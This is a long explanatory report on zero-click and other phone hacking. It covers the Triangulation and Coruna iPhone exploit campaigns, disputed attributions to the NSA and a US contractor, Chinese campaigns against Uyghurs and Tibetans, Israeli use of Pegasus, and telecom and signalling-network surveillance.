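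The original attachment was the hardest part to get, because it deleted itself as soon as it had worked. The investigators altered a few bytes of it while a phone was downloading it. The phone could no longer open the file, so the exploit never ran, and the key to decrypt the attachment stayed in the phone's message database. The investigators then copied the key from a backup and decrypted the attachment.

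Had the implant survived a restart, Kaspersky would have had fewer chances to intercept the chain.

### Russia's accusation against the NSA

Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, accused the United States a few hours before Kaspersky's announcement, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. According to *Russia says US hacked thousands of iPhones in spy plot; Apple denies*, the FSB said American intelligence had infected several thousand iPhones belonging to Russians and to diplomats in Russia and the former Soviet Union, including some from Israel, Syria, China and NATO countries.

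The FSB also alleged, without giving evidence, "close cooperation" between Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. Apple replied that it had never worked with any government to put a backdoor into its products and never would. The NSA declined to comment.

Kaspersky would not back the accusation. Its researcher Igor Kuznetsov said the company had investigated only its own network and could not comment on who was responsible or whether thousands of other people had been targets. "It's very hard to attribute anything to anyone," he told Reuters. According to a Bloomberg story in Fortune (2023), Kaspersky did say Russian authorities had indicated the two cases were linked. A Moscow company has no obvious reason to protect the NSA, so its refusal suggests that it could not identify the operator from the technical evidence.

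Oleg Shakirov, a foreign policy expert quoted in The Record's *Russia accuses US of hacking thousands of Apple devices to spy on* (2023), called the FSB's statement "quasi-attribution" because it was specific but lacked technical detail. Western reference works have been just as careful about attribution. MITRE, an American nonprofit that catalogues hacking techniques, calls the attackers "unidentified". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Russian iPhone users* (2023) names the NSA only as the agency that Russian security services blamed.

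The accusation against the NSA is more plausible than the one against Apple. The United States has both the skill for such an attack and an interest in diplomats posted to Russia, though other countries do too. Only the use of the undocumented hardware feature might have required Apple's help, and the attackers might have learned about that feature in other ways. Apple also fixed the flaws after Kaspersky reported them.

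### Four years before anyone noticed

Triangulation ran for about four years before Kaspersky noticed it, even though the company's own employees were among the victims. One phone record that Kaspersky published shows signs of infection in October 2021, more than a year before the company's network monitoring picked up the odd traffic. Kaspersky was well placed to investigate because it controlled the network its employees' phones were using, could record the traffic, and had experts who could analyze the malware. It also had a commercial reason to publish. The company was "quite confident" that it was not the main target. The main targets either did not notice the attack or did not report it publicly.

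The campaign may also have been much larger than the 20 targets assumed earlier for an agency. The attackers hit dozens of people at Kaspersky alone. If the FSB is right about several thousand phones, the earlier formula gives a rough idea of how hard each attack was to catch. Suppose the attackers infected 3,000 phones before Kaspersky noticed anything:

| Chance that one attack leads to exposure (illustrative) | Chance of 3,000 attacks without exposure |
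|---|---|
| 0.01% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 1% | almost 0% |

On these assumptions, the average chance of exposure per infected phone was probably below one in a thousand. But the FSB has an interest in exaggerating, and a campaign with far fewer targets could have lasted four years even if each attack was easier to catch.

The attackers also risked exposure by choosing to spy on a security company, even with two validators. An agency that avoided such targets might never appear in the public record. Triangulation can't show how many campaigns have gone unnoticed this way, because researchers would have no record of them whether there were few or many.

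### Coruna's three known users

The second case came to light in March 2026, when Google and the American security company iVerify published reports on Coruna. The kit contains 23 exploits, which form five complete chains against iPhones running iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1, versions that Apple released between 2019 and 2023. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes three successive users:

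| When Google saw it | User | Delivery | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A customer of an unnamed surveillance company | Web code that chose an exploit to suit the phone | Not public |
| Summer 2025 | UNC6353, a suspected Russian espionage group | Hidden frames on hacked Ukrainian websites | Selected iPhone users in one area |
| End of 2025 | UNC6691, criminals operating from China | Fake financial and cryptocurrency websites | Anyone who visited on a vulnerable iPhone |

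Coruna works through web pages, so it is zero-click only in a loose sense. It stops if the phone is in Lockdown Mode, Apple's optional high-security setting.

Only the criminals attacked indiscriminately. Their implant searched for cryptocurrency wallets and notes containing phrases such as "bank account". iVerify called the activity the "first known mass iOS attack", according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026).

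The criminals also made the most revealing mistake, which was to use a debugging version of the kit on one site. That version still contained the developers' internal names for the exploits and for Coruna itself. Google had obtained only parts of the kit from the first two users, but it collected all five exploit chains from the criminals' sites. If an agency's contractor did build Coruna, the agency couldn't prevent this exposure once someone else had the tool, however carefully it used the tool itself.

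Google does not know how the kit passed from one user to the next but suggests there is an active market for "second hand" zero-day exploits.

### The code Coruna shares with Triangulation

Two of Coruna's exploits attack flaws that Kaspersky had first found in Triangulation. That was weak evidence of a connection, because details of both flaws had long been public and other researchers had written their own exploits for them. Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026) compares the code itself. Kaspersky could collect every component because some of the criminals' download links still worked when Google published its report.

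An analysis of Coruna found that one of its five kernel exploits was an updated version of the one used in Triangulation. All five were built on the same framework and shared code. The developers wrote two of the other four after Triangulation was discovered.

The device checks in Coruna's copy of the old exploit support this conclusion. The exploit stopped working when Apple fixed the flaw in a test version of iOS 16.5. Yet the copy checks for iOS 17.2 and Apple's M3 processors, which came out months later and which it cannot attack. According to Kaspersky, the developers added these checks to the shared code for newer exploits, and they ended up in the old one when somebody rebuilt it.

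Whoever updated Coruna almost certainly had Triangulation's source code, and was still developing the framework around December 2023. Kaspersky had deprived the attackers of four zero-days and access to an unknown number of phones, but the developers could continue their work by fitting new exploits into their existing framework.

Shared source code does not prove that the same people ran the attacks, because a contractor can supply several agencies and a thief can copy its files. But investigators can use the finding to try to identify Triangulation's operator through its supplier, about which Coruna offers more evidence.

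### Former employees point to Trenchant

That evidence comes mainly from two former employees of L3Harris, an American defence contractor. They told the news site TechCrunch that L3Harris's hacking division, Trenchant, had developed Coruna "at least in part" (Schneier, 2026, *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*). Both knew the company's iPhone tools and spoke anonymously because they did not have permission to discuss their work.

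TechCrunch reports that Trenchant sells only to the US government and its Five Eyes allies. TechNadu's *US Contractor Trenchant Reportedly Linked to Global iPhone Hacking Toolkit Coruna* reports that Trenchant developed the software only for authorised Western intelligence agencies. That would make Coruna closer to an agency's own tools than to mercenary spyware.

The code is consistent with the former employees' account. Google Threat Intelligence Group found extensive comments in the code, written in what it judged to be native English, and researchers quoted by Nextgov thought the kit might have started as an American tool. Neither is strong evidence for that account, since vendors in many countries employ English speakers.

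Linking Triangulation to a Five Eyes agency this way depends on three judgements. Suppose, for illustration, that someone is 90% confident in Kaspersky's code comparison, 80% confident that Trenchant built the part Coruna shares with Triangulation, and 90% confident that only Trenchant's approved customers had that code while Triangulation was running. If the judgements are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%. A reader who distrusts anonymous sources would choose lower percentages. A Five Eyes operator still looks more likely than not, especially as the FSB had blamed the United States almost three years before anyone publicly linked the code to an American contractor. It remains unknown which of the five countries it was.

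### The case of Peter Williams

A criminal case shows that exploits did leak from Trenchant. Peter Williams, an Australian who had been a general manager there, pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets. The Department of Justice said he took at least eight "cyber-exploit components" that his employer meant to sell only to the US government and select allies. SecurityWeek's *Ex-US Defense Contractor Executive Jailed for Selling Exploits to Russia* reports that the thefts ran from April 2022 to June 2025.

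Williams sold the components to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* identifies the broker as Operation Zero. In 2026 a court in Washington sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency and property including a house, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

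Williams may have leaked Coruna. The dates fit, because its newest exploits work on versions of iOS from the period of his thefts, and a suspected Russian group was using the kit by summer 2025. Schneier writes that an employee seems to have sold Coruna to the Russian government.

No public evidence establishes that, however. The conviction concerns sales to a broker, and nobody has shown that the eight components were part of Coruna's 23 exploits. Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built ‘Coruna’ iPhone Hacking Toolkit* points out that it remains unclear how the kit leaked. Another employee, a customer or a hacker could have taken it, or someone could have recovered parts of it from an attacked phone. Kaspersky's evidence of rebuilt source code makes it unlikely that recovery from a phone fully explains the leak.

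Williams's thefts can't explain how Triangulation began, either, because the earliest known infections took place about three years before he stole anything. A Russian broker's customers are also unlikely to have attacked a Russian security company and, if the FSB is right, thousands of phones in and around Russia.

### When "surveillance vendor" may mean an agency

Google first linked Coruna to a customer of a surveillance company, but named neither the company nor the customer. That description may have been accurate even if the customer was an intelligence agency. If the company was Trenchant, the customer was presumably a Five Eyes government, and what looked like another mercenary spyware case was a top-tier agency's operation. If it was a different company, the kit had probably already reached people other than its intended users by February 2025.

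The distinction between mercenary spyware vendors and government contractors matters for the public record because researchers often find an exploit before they know who made it. A professional-looking tool with several users resembles mercenary spyware. But a tool that a contractor built for five allied governments would look similar, especially if some of its code later reached brokers and criminals.

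One of Coruna's flaws was already publicly known, but no operator had been named. In January 2024 Apple fixed a zero-day in WebKit, the software that displays web pages in Safari, and credited no outside researcher. More than a year later, Google caught the surveillance company's customer using an exploit for that flaw on an iPhone that lacked the fix. Other unattributed zero-days may also belong to agencies, though many surely belong to vendors.

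This kind of mislabelling cannot explain the six clear mercenary campaigns, because more specific evidence ties each of them to NSO or Paragon. The cases most likely to be an agency's work are those that researchers have attributed to an unnamed vendor or to no one.

### China's accusation over its time centre

China has since linked Triangulation to the NSA as well. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the agency of hacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. Fortune (2025) reported that the ministry said the NSA had exploited the messaging service of a foreign phone brand it did not name to steal data from employees' devices in 2022.

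*铁证如山!美方网攻我国授时中心过程公布*, an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, carries a longer account from CNCERT, China's national cyber-emergency centre. CNCERT says the NSA used Triangulation against more than ten devices at China's National Time Service Center between 24 March 2022 and 11 April 2023. In September 2022 the attackers allegedly took the login details for an office computer from a network administrator's phone. CNCERT says they then logged in to the computer more than 80 times between April and August 2023, and later spread through the internal network with 42 hacking tools.

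CNCERT gives far more evidence about the computers than about the phones. It lists server addresses and describes similarities between one of the tools and DanderSpritz, a hacking platform it attributes to the NSA. For the phones, it gives dates and an approximate number of devices, but no forensic traces that outsiders could compare with Kaspersky's. The dates fall within the period when Triangulation was known to be active. But Kaspersky had published the campaign's traces and server names more than two years before CNCERT's report, so CNCERT could have used them to identify a real infection, or could have used a well-known name to strengthen its case.

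The American embassy in Beijing declined to address the specific accusations, according to TechInformed. If China is right, at least one more Triangulation victim discovered something and did not disclose it publicly for some time. The FSB had already named Chinese diplomats among the targets in 2023. But China's accusation adds little to Russia's, because both countries have political reasons to blame the United States and neither has published phone evidence that independent researchers could use to check the claim.

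### What leaked documents add

Leaked documents leave less doubt that American agencies have developed phone implants. An NSA catalogue published by the German magazine Der Spiegel in 2013 describes DROPOUTJEEP, an implant for the iPhone. People usually group the catalogue with the documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The Stack quotes a list of functions that matches the DROPOUTJEEP entry, including copying files, text messages and contacts, finding the phone's location, and switching on its microphone and camera.

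That list is much the same as the one for Pegasus, but the DROPOUTJEEP entry dates from about 2008 and does not describe a zero-click attack. The NSA planned to install DROPOUTJEEP through close access to the phone at first, and to develop remote installation later.

The more recent Vault 7 documents, which WikiLeaks published in 2017, describe a CIA branch that developed attacks on iPhones and Android phones. By WikiLeaks' account, the CIA wrote some of its exploits itself, obtained others from the NSA and Britain's GCHQ, and bought some from contractors. So even one of the world's richest intelligence agencies bought exploits, and members of the Five Eyes were sharing phone exploits well before Coruna.

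Neither leak reveals how many phones the agencies hacked or how often they used zero-click exploits. Samples of the implants have also been scarce. Researchers widely link a hacking group called the Equation Group to the NSA. *The “Quantum” System Penetrates Apple Phones*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, reports that by 2016 researchers had found the group's malware for Windows, Linux, Solaris and other computer systems, but none for iPhones or Android phones had officially surfaced.

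Shortly after Kaspersky announced Triangulation, Antiy released an analysis of an older iPhone sample, which it attributed to the Equation Group. Antiy's *Airborne Delivery and Covert Penetration* compares the older attack with Triangulation, but could confirm only that they used similar tactics. Shared code, like the code that ties Triangulation to Coruna, would have been much stronger evidence of a common developer.

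## What is known of Chinese and Israeli state phone hacking?

Chinese operators have hacked phones in several exposed campaigns, nearly all against Uyghurs, Tibetans and other communities that Beijing treats as a threat. These attacks used infected websites, links and malicious apps. Nobody has confirmed one that arrived as a zero-click message. Spyware from Israeli companies has turned up around the world, but no researcher has published an implant that Israeli intelligence built for itself.

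### Campaigns against Uyghurs, Tibetans and Taiwanese

| Campaign or spyware | Delivery | Exploits | Known targets | Basis for the link to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites that Google exposed in 2019 | Hacked websites | Five iPhone chains using 14 flaws, some of them zero-days | Visitors to Uyghur sites | Choice of targets |
| Poison Carp, 2018–19 | Links sent over WhatsApp | One iPhone chain and eight Android browser exploits, no zero-days | Senior Tibetans | Choice of targets, code and a web address shared with the Uyghur campaigns |
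| Insomnia, 2020 | Hacked websites | One iPhone chain, using a flaw Apple had already fixed | Visitors to Uyghur sites | The security company Volexity's attribution to a state-sponsored group |
| BadBazaar, since 2018 | Malicious apps | None needed, since the owner installs the app | Uyghurs, Tibetans, Taiwanese | Servers shared with a Chinese-backed group |
| Moonshine, since 2018 or earlier | Links and malicious apps | The eight Android exploits from Poison Carp | Tibetans, Uyghurs | Mandarin in the code, overlap with a Chinese company's servers |

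The last two rows are spyware families that may have had several users. Moonshine first came to light as Poison Carp's Android kit.

### Websites that infected their visitors

In early 2019 Google found a small group of hacked websites that attacked every iPhone that visited them. If the attack worked, it installed an implant that could steal messages and photos and report the phone's location in real time. Beer (2019), of Google's Project Zero team, estimated that the sites had thousands of visitors a week. The sites used five exploit chains, which covered almost every version from iOS 10 to iOS 12. On 1 February Google told Apple about the flaws that were still unpatched, and Apple fixed them six days later.

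Beer named neither the attacker nor the community. Apple confirmed in *A message about iOS security* (2019) that the attack affected fewer than a dozen sites, all focused on Uyghur content. But it objected to Google's description of a campaign against iPhones "en masse", and said the attacks had lasted about two months, not two years.

The companies' estimates differed partly because Google dated the exploits, while Apple dated the attacks on these particular websites. The oldest chain used techniques from around the time of iOS 10, so Beer (2019), in *In-the-wild iOS Exploit Chain 1*, concluded that the group had probably been able to attack fully updated iPhones for at least two years. The group could have used its earlier exploits elsewhere.

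The difference between Apple's and Google's dates matters for judging how hard such an attack is to catch. If the sites had 2,000 visits a week, they would have had 16,000 in Apple's eight weeks or 208,000 in Google's two years. For the attackers to have had an even chance of lasting that long, the chance of exposure per visit would have to be about 1 in 23,000 on Apple's dates or 1 in 300,000 on Google's. The chance per phone would be higher, because many visitors used other devices or came back repeatedly. On either set of dates, attackers could infect a lot of people before anyone noticed.

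Volexity soon reported that hacked Uyghur websites were attacking Android phones too, according to The Next Web's *Surveillance campaign targeting Uyghur Muslims affected not just iOS, but Android too* (2019). Volexity called the group responsible Evil Eye. The group went quiet after the publicity, but SecurityWeek reported that it resumed its attacks in January 2020 through several of the same websites. This time it installed an iPhone implant that Volexity named Insomnia. The exploit worked on iOS 12.3 to 12.3.2, and Apple had fixed the flaw in July 2019, according to The Hacker News (2020). The group could therefore infect only people who had not updated their phones for about six months.

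Evil Eye also became more selective about whom it infected. Facebook's *Taking Action Against Hackers in China* (Dvilyanski and Gleicher, 2021) found that the group checked a visitor's IP address, browser, country and language settings before sending the iPhone malware. Most of the targets were Uyghurs living abroad, in countries such as Turkey, Kazakhstan and the United States. Facebook put the number of people affected at fewer than 500, according to WNYC's *Chinese Hackers Made Fake Facebook Profiles, Apps To Spy On Uyghur Activists*.

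These website attacks are zero-click only in the loose sense that also covers APT29's attacks. Adding the 2019 websites and Insomnia to the eleven campaigns counted earlier would raise the number run by state groups or programmes from two to four, while the number that used mercenary spyware would remain seven.

### Messages to the Dalai Lama's office

Poison Carp chose its targets individually. In November 2018, staff of the Dalai Lama's private office, members of the Tibetan parliament in exile and others began receiving WhatsApp messages from strangers. One sender claimed to run the refugee team at Amnesty International's Hong Kong branch. He asked a human rights worker about a recent self-immolation in Tibet, chatted for a while and then sent a link.

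Citizen Lab's *Missing Link* (2019) documents 17 attempts, 15 of them within four days. The targets remembered clicking in eight of those 15, but none of the phones was vulnerable, so none was infected. The attackers' iPhone exploits were at least four months out of date. On Android, the Moonshine kit had eight browser exploits and chose one to suit the phone. At least four were copies of code that security researchers had posted online. A successful attack would have replaced a little-used file inside an app such as Facebook, so that the spyware started whenever the owner opened the app.

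The targets reported the messages to TibCERT, a security team set up by Tibetan organisations, and it shared samples with Citizen Lab.

### Apps that their targets installed

BadBazaar uses no exploits. Its developers hide it in apps that people want, such as a prayer app, an English–Uyghur dictionary or a video player. The mobile security company Lookout (2022) collected 111 samples dating back to late 2018 and found more than 70% of the apps in Uyghur-language channels. A 2025 advisory from Britain's NCSC and partner agencies describes versions for both iPhone and Android. The operators also made YouTube tutorials to promote their apps.

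Moonshine now also spreads through malicious apps. They ask only for permissions that suit their apparent purpose, so a careful user might see nothing wrong. The operators' control panel records whether each infected phone gives access to contacts, location, call records and texts, which would help anyone managing many victims.

### From exiles' phones to the Chinese state

Most of the evidence against Beijing is the choice of victims and the overlaps between campaigns. Poison Carp used one of the five iPhone exploit chains that Google had found, and what looked like an earlier version of the same implant. It also used a web address that Volexity had found in the code of a hacked Uyghur site. In 2019 Citizen Lab concluded that one operator, or a closely coordinated group, was probably behind all three campaigns.

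Facebook's investigators disagreed in part. They considered Poison Carp separate from Evil Eye, although both used some of the same malware. They traced some of Evil Eye's Android tools to two Chinese companies, Beijing Best United Technology and Dalian 9Rush Technology. But DW reported that Facebook found no direct link between the hackers and the Chinese government.

The evidence on the two app families also does not link them to a specific government office. Lookout linked BadBazaar to APT15, a Chinese-backed hacking group, through shared servers and methods. The NCSC found that some of Moonshine's control panels overlapped with login pages for products labelled "UPSEC", one of which is called "Key Person Data Restoration System". The trade publication Intelligence Online links the UPSEC name to a security company in Sichuan.

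China is still by far the most likely sponsor, because few other governments would have a reason to target both Uyghurs and Tibetans for years with several iPhone exploit chains. It is much less clear which Chinese agency ordered the work or who carried it out.

### A spyware market inside one country

Contractors would explain many of these overlaps, because a company can sell the same tools to several agencies. Leaked files from the contractor I-Soon list customers including the Ministry of State Security, the army and local police bureaus. According to Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales*, published in April 2026, the files show prices of about $55,000 for collecting data from Vietnam's economy ministry and $15,000 for access to a Vietnamese traffic police website. Citizen Lab now tracks I-Soon under the name Poison Carp, which suggests that a contractor sent the WhatsApp messages to the Tibetans.

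American prosecutors have described the same system. In March 2025 they charged 12 Chinese nationals over hacking campaigns against dissidents, news organisations and American agencies, Fortune (2025) reported. The accused included police officers and employees of a private hacking company. Some of the hackers allegedly broke into systems on their own initiative and then sold the data to the Chinese government.

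After the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reported on Beijing's harassment of critics abroad, two groups began impersonating ICIJ journalists and Chinese whistleblowers. Citizen Lab investigated with the ICIJ and published the findings in *Tall Tales*, which calls the groups Glitter Carp and Sequin Carp. Citizen Lab has high confidence that both worked for the Chinese government but only medium confidence that they were contractors.

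The case that Glitter Carp and Sequin Carp are contractors rests on their behavior. Glitter Carp's targets ranged from Uyghur activists to Taiwan's semiconductor industry, as if it were working through several unrelated contracts. Sequin Carp invented elaborate characters, but when its one technical trick failed, it tried the same trick again. Citizen Lab argues that a state agency would have had a narrower focus and more techniques. That is plausible, but a poorly equipped government unit taking orders from several parts of the state might behave in much the same way.

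Taiwanese investigators have since added evidence that private companies were involved. In July 2026 they announced charges against two executives for leasing accounts on the messaging app LINE to a company in Xiamen for about $161 per account, according to ICIJ. The company allegedly has ties to China's "cyber army", whose hackers used the accounts to pose as journalists.

These operations targeted email accounts and computers, and Citizen Lab did not report any phone implants. But ICIJ reported that when Kuochun Hung, an executive at the Taiwanese media outlet Watchout, complained that his phone was malfunctioning, a fake journalist offered to send him a new Samsung. It never arrived, so nobody knows whether it would have contained spyware, which would not have required an exploit if installed before delivery.

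### Broad and narrow targeting by the same state

If spyware is more likely to be exposed when it has many targets, a state should get caught mostly in its broad campaigns. China's record fits this prediction. Researchers have exposed Chinese phone spyware aimed at whole communities, but nobody has published a comparable implant from the phone of someone like a foreign minister.

Poison Carp is an awkward case, however, because Citizen Lab saw only 17 attempts. The chance of the campaign being exposed would be under 2% if each attempt had a 0.1% chance of exposing it, and 83% if each had a 10% chance. The 10% figure seems more realistic when attackers send visible messages to people who know where to report them. The full campaign may have been larger, because the short links to the iPhone exploit had recorded 140 clicks by September 2019, although some may have come from investigators.

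The communities China attacks also get help from groups like Citizen Lab, so the record doesn't fully show whether Chinese campaigns are exposed because they have many targets or because those targets have access to forensic help. Google's discovery started with the websites, not a victim's phone, and Lookout worked from samples of BadBazaar. Both are evidence that broad campaigns come to light even when no activist has a phone examined. Western agencies also help expose China's tools. The NSA and the Australian and Canadian signals intelligence agencies contributed to the 2025 advisory, and they are unlikely to expose their own implants.

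Different people may also carry out broad surveillance and narrowly targeted spying. A local police bureau that wants to watch exiles can hire a cheap contractor, while the Ministry of State Security may use better tools and more careful staff against a foreign leader. Poison Carp and Insomnia relied on exploits for flaws that already had fixes, so their operators lost little when they were exposed. Citizen Lab thinks Glitter Carp was "seemingly unconstrained by the fear of discovery or consequences".

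The 2019 websites complicate that explanation, because they used exploits that worked on fully updated iPhones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, pointed out that a million-dollar exploit costs a million dollars per person when used against one activist, but an attacker who can monitor thousands of people may find it worth the price.

China's record therefore gives only modest support to the target-list explanation. In the exposed campaigns, long target lists tend to occur together with cheap tools and indifference to discovery, and no narrow campaign has been exposed for comparison.

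### Israel and its vendors

The term "Israeli spyware" usually refers to where the vendor is based rather than who is using the spyware. Former members of Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the NSA, founded NSO in 2010 (The Soufan Center, 2021). Israel's defence ministry licenses the company's exports, so Israel has some influence over who can buy Pegasus.

Israeli agencies also buy commercial spyware. In 2022 a Justice Ministry inquiry confirmed that the police had used a version of Pegasus. This reveals little about what Unit 8200 or the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, can do with their own tools.

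The strongest evidence of Israeli phone hacking against Palestinians also involves Pegasus. In November 2021 Front Line Defenders, a human rights group based in Ireland, reported finding it on the phones of six Palestinian rights workers. Citizen Lab and Amnesty International confirmed the infections, which dated from July 2020 to April 2021. At least three of the six worked for organisations that Israel designated as terrorist groups in October 2021.

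The investigators found an implant in this case but did not identify its operator. Four of the phones had Israeli numbers, which NSO said the exported versions of Pegasus could not attack. An Israeli security agency is therefore the most likely operator, though this is unproven.

If Israel was responsible, a state with top-tier agencies chose a vendor's product for this job. The choice would make sense, because Pegasus was available and investigators already knew it well. Finding it on an activist's phone would not expose any exploit Israel had developed for itself, and would leave doubt about who had used it.

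### The guards' phones in Tehran

On 16 June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, Israel bombed a bunker in Tehran where Iran's Supreme National Security Council was meeting. The officials had come without phones, but the guards waiting outside had theirs. That August the New York Times reported, citing Israeli and Iranian officials, that Israel had hacked the guards' phones and used them to find the meeting.

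These accounts describe location tracking. "Hacked" may mean that Israel put an implant on the phones, but an intelligence service can also locate a phone through the mobile network, an ordinary app or advertising data. No researcher has published an exploit, malware or a forensic trace from the guards' phones. The case is good evidence that Israel uses phones to find people, but not that it used a zero-click attack.

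### What the missing implants can show

No zero-click implant has been publicly confirmed as the Chinese or Israeli state's own. For China, the closest candidate is NICKNAME, a possible iMessage attack that iVerify has suggested is linked to China. Chinese hackers have also accessed people's texts and calls through telecom networks, which doesn't require an implant on each phone.

The lack of exposed cases is stronger evidence against broad campaigns than against narrow ones. If, as before, each attack has a 0.1% chance of leading to exposure, a campaign of zero-click messages to 2,000 people would have about a 14% chance of staying hidden. Ten campaigns against 20 people each, or 200 attacks in total, would have an 82% chance of all staying hidden.

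China is unlikely to have sent zero-click messages to thousands of Uyghurs and Tibetans for years, because security researchers have watched those communities closely and caught many other attacks on them. But the lack of known cases is poor evidence that China has never used zero-click attacks against a few dozen foreign officials.

The absence of known cases is even weaker evidence about Israel. Rights groups examine Palestinian activists' phones, but Israel could spy on those activists with Pegasus and keep its own tools for Iranian officials. If Iran's investigators found an implant on an official's phone, their government could keep the discovery secret.

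## Do top-tier agencies hack phones less often, or are they named less often?

A top-tier agency could be missing from the public record because it gets what it wants without hacking many phones, or because whoever catches it doesn't name it. The best evidence for the first explanation is China's access to American phone companies, and the best evidence for the second is a Western operation that Google shut down without revealing who ran it.

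### Salt Typhoon and the phone companies

Salt Typhoon, a suspected Chinese state hacking group, broke into at least nine American phone and internet companies, including Verizon and AT&T. Claims Journal's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026) reports that the hackers targeted the phones of leading politicians, among them Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. They may not have needed to install anything on those phones, since the companies' systems hold a lot of information about their customers.

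The FBI and the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, said in a joint statement that the hackers stole customers' call records and copied information that police and prosecutors had requested under court orders. The hackers also got the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The court-ordered requests might have shown Beijing whom American investigators were watching.

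The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warned that such data could help Chinese intelligence follow its targets' communications and movements around the world. The FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), the advisory that the Centre was summarising, also lists transport and hotel networks among those compromised.

By breaking into a single phone company instead of hacking individual phones, an agency can get records on millions of people, including some who only become interesting later. The break-in leaves no traces on their phones for Citizen Lab to find.

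### Finding a phone through the network

An attacker can also locate a phone without breaking into its owner's phone company. Mobile networks send each other signalling messages to route calls and texts to customers who are travelling. The older protocol for these messages, SS7, has no way to check who sent them. Someone who rents or fakes a foreign operator's address can therefore request a subscriber's location, and the network may return the nearest cell tower.

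*Bad Connection*, a Citizen Lab report (Miller and Lange, 2026), reconstructs one such attempt. On 25 November 2024, a Middle Eastern network received messages from a Cambodian operator's address requesting the internal identifier behind a phone number. The attackers then tried to locate the phone with queries from networks in several other countries. The target was a well-known company executive. In a second campaign, the attackers sent a text message with hidden commands for the SIM card, meant to make the phone report its location.

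The attackers sent queries through the Diameter protocol as well as SS7. CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade group, says 4G and 5G networks don't use SS7, but 4G and most 5G networks do use Diameter for roaming. Miller and Lange found that operators have largely failed to switch on Diameter's better security features.

These attacks rarely become public because few people outside the phone industry can see the traffic, so an agency that relied on them would almost never appear in the record of phone hacking. But Miller and Lange tie both campaigns to suspected commercial vendors, not to agencies. They list Salt Typhoon and two other state groups separately, as examples of governments hacking phone companies. Vendors' clients can therefore also use signalling networks instead of implants, so this route doesn't by itself explain why those clients get caught with implants and agencies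 don't.

### What only an implant provides

The other routes all have gaps, and modern encryption has made some of those gaps larger:

| Route | What it can provide | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Phone company | Call records, ordinary calls and texts, approximate location | Messages in encrypted apps, files on the phone |
| Signalling network | Approximate location, sometimes calls and texts | The same |
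| Cloud account | Email, photos, documents, some backups | Data encrypted with a key only the user has, live sound |
| Legal order | Whatever a company holds and can read | Companies outside the government's reach |
| Tampering before delivery | Much the same as an implant | Phones already in use |
| Human source | Documents, conversations, passwords | Anything the source can't reach |
| Implant | Messages in encrypted apps, stored files, live microphone and camera | Phones the operator has no working exploit for |

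A phone company can see that two people are using WhatsApp, but it can't read their messages. An implant on the phone can read them, because the phone has to decrypt the messages to display them. The implant can also record conversations in the room when nobody is making a call.

Most governments can order their own phone companies to tap calls, yet many still bought Pegasus, and in 2019 its operators attacked 456 people in Mexico alone. If access to phone companies were a good enough substitute for spyware, governments would buy much less of it for use at home.

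Top-tier agencies have better alternatives to phone hacking than most spyware clients do. The United States can serve legal orders on the American companies that store much of the world's email and photos, and China can do the same to the companies behind its own popular apps. Chinese state-owned carriers also operate abroad. DiMolfetta's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026) reports that three of them kept equipment, data centre space or network connections in the United States. One carrier's network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, though that doesn't prove the carrier helped the hackers.

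Agencies would be harder to catch even if other methods replaced only some of their phone hacking. Suppose an agency has 1,000 targets and can get what it needs on 900 of them without hacking their phones. If each phone attack has a 0.1% chance of exposing the campaign, hacking all 1,000 phones would create a 63% chance of exposure, while hacking only the remaining 100 would create a chance of about 10%. The agency would still be hacking phones, but it would rarely appear in the public record.

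Other kinds of access can also lead to more phone hacking. Call records help an agency decide whose phone is worth an exploit. Some of the signalling queries Miller and Lange observed were for the phone's serial number, which identifies the model and helps an attacker choose the right exploit. One Italian supplier on their list offers spyware and signalling surveillance together.

French agencies have plenty of other ways to get information, but requests in France to collect data from computers and phones more than doubled between 2020 and 2024. This is a reason to doubt that other methods are replacing device hacking.

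Agencies clearly have alternatives to hacking phones, but nobody outside them knows how many fewer phones they hack as a result. This explanation is most convincing for China, because Salt Typhoon is known to have reached politicians' communications through phone companies. It is less convincing for targets who use encrypted apps and keep little in the cloud, as officials with good security advice probably do.

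### How the operator's name gets lost

Even when someone detects an attack, the public may never learn who was behind it. Google left 48 of the 90 zero-days it counted for 2025 unattributed. Agencies probably used some of them. But investigators often have an exploit without good evidence of who used it, so a missing name doesn't mean Google is hiding one.

A software fix reveals even less. Apple's security notes describe the flaw and may credit the person who reported it, by name or anonymously, but they don't normally identify the attacker. Google didn't publish anything about who had used one of Coruna's exploits until more than two years after Apple fixed the flaw.

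Apple has also changed how it describes the threat to users. Its support page used to refer to "state-sponsored attackers", and Quartz found similar wording in an archived copy from 15 January 2024. In April 2024, Apple instead warned users in 92 countries of a "mercenary spyware attack" and rewrote the page to match, according to Reuters' *Apple drops term ‘state-sponsored’ attacks from its threat notification policy*.

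In October 2023, Indian opposition leaders said Apple had warned them of state-sponsored attacks. Inc42's *Apple Revamps Threat Notification Policy, Drops The Term ‘State-Sponsored’* cites a report that Apple later dropped the term "state-sponsored" after repeated pressure from the Indian government. This is stronger evidence that the pressure came before the change than that it caused it.

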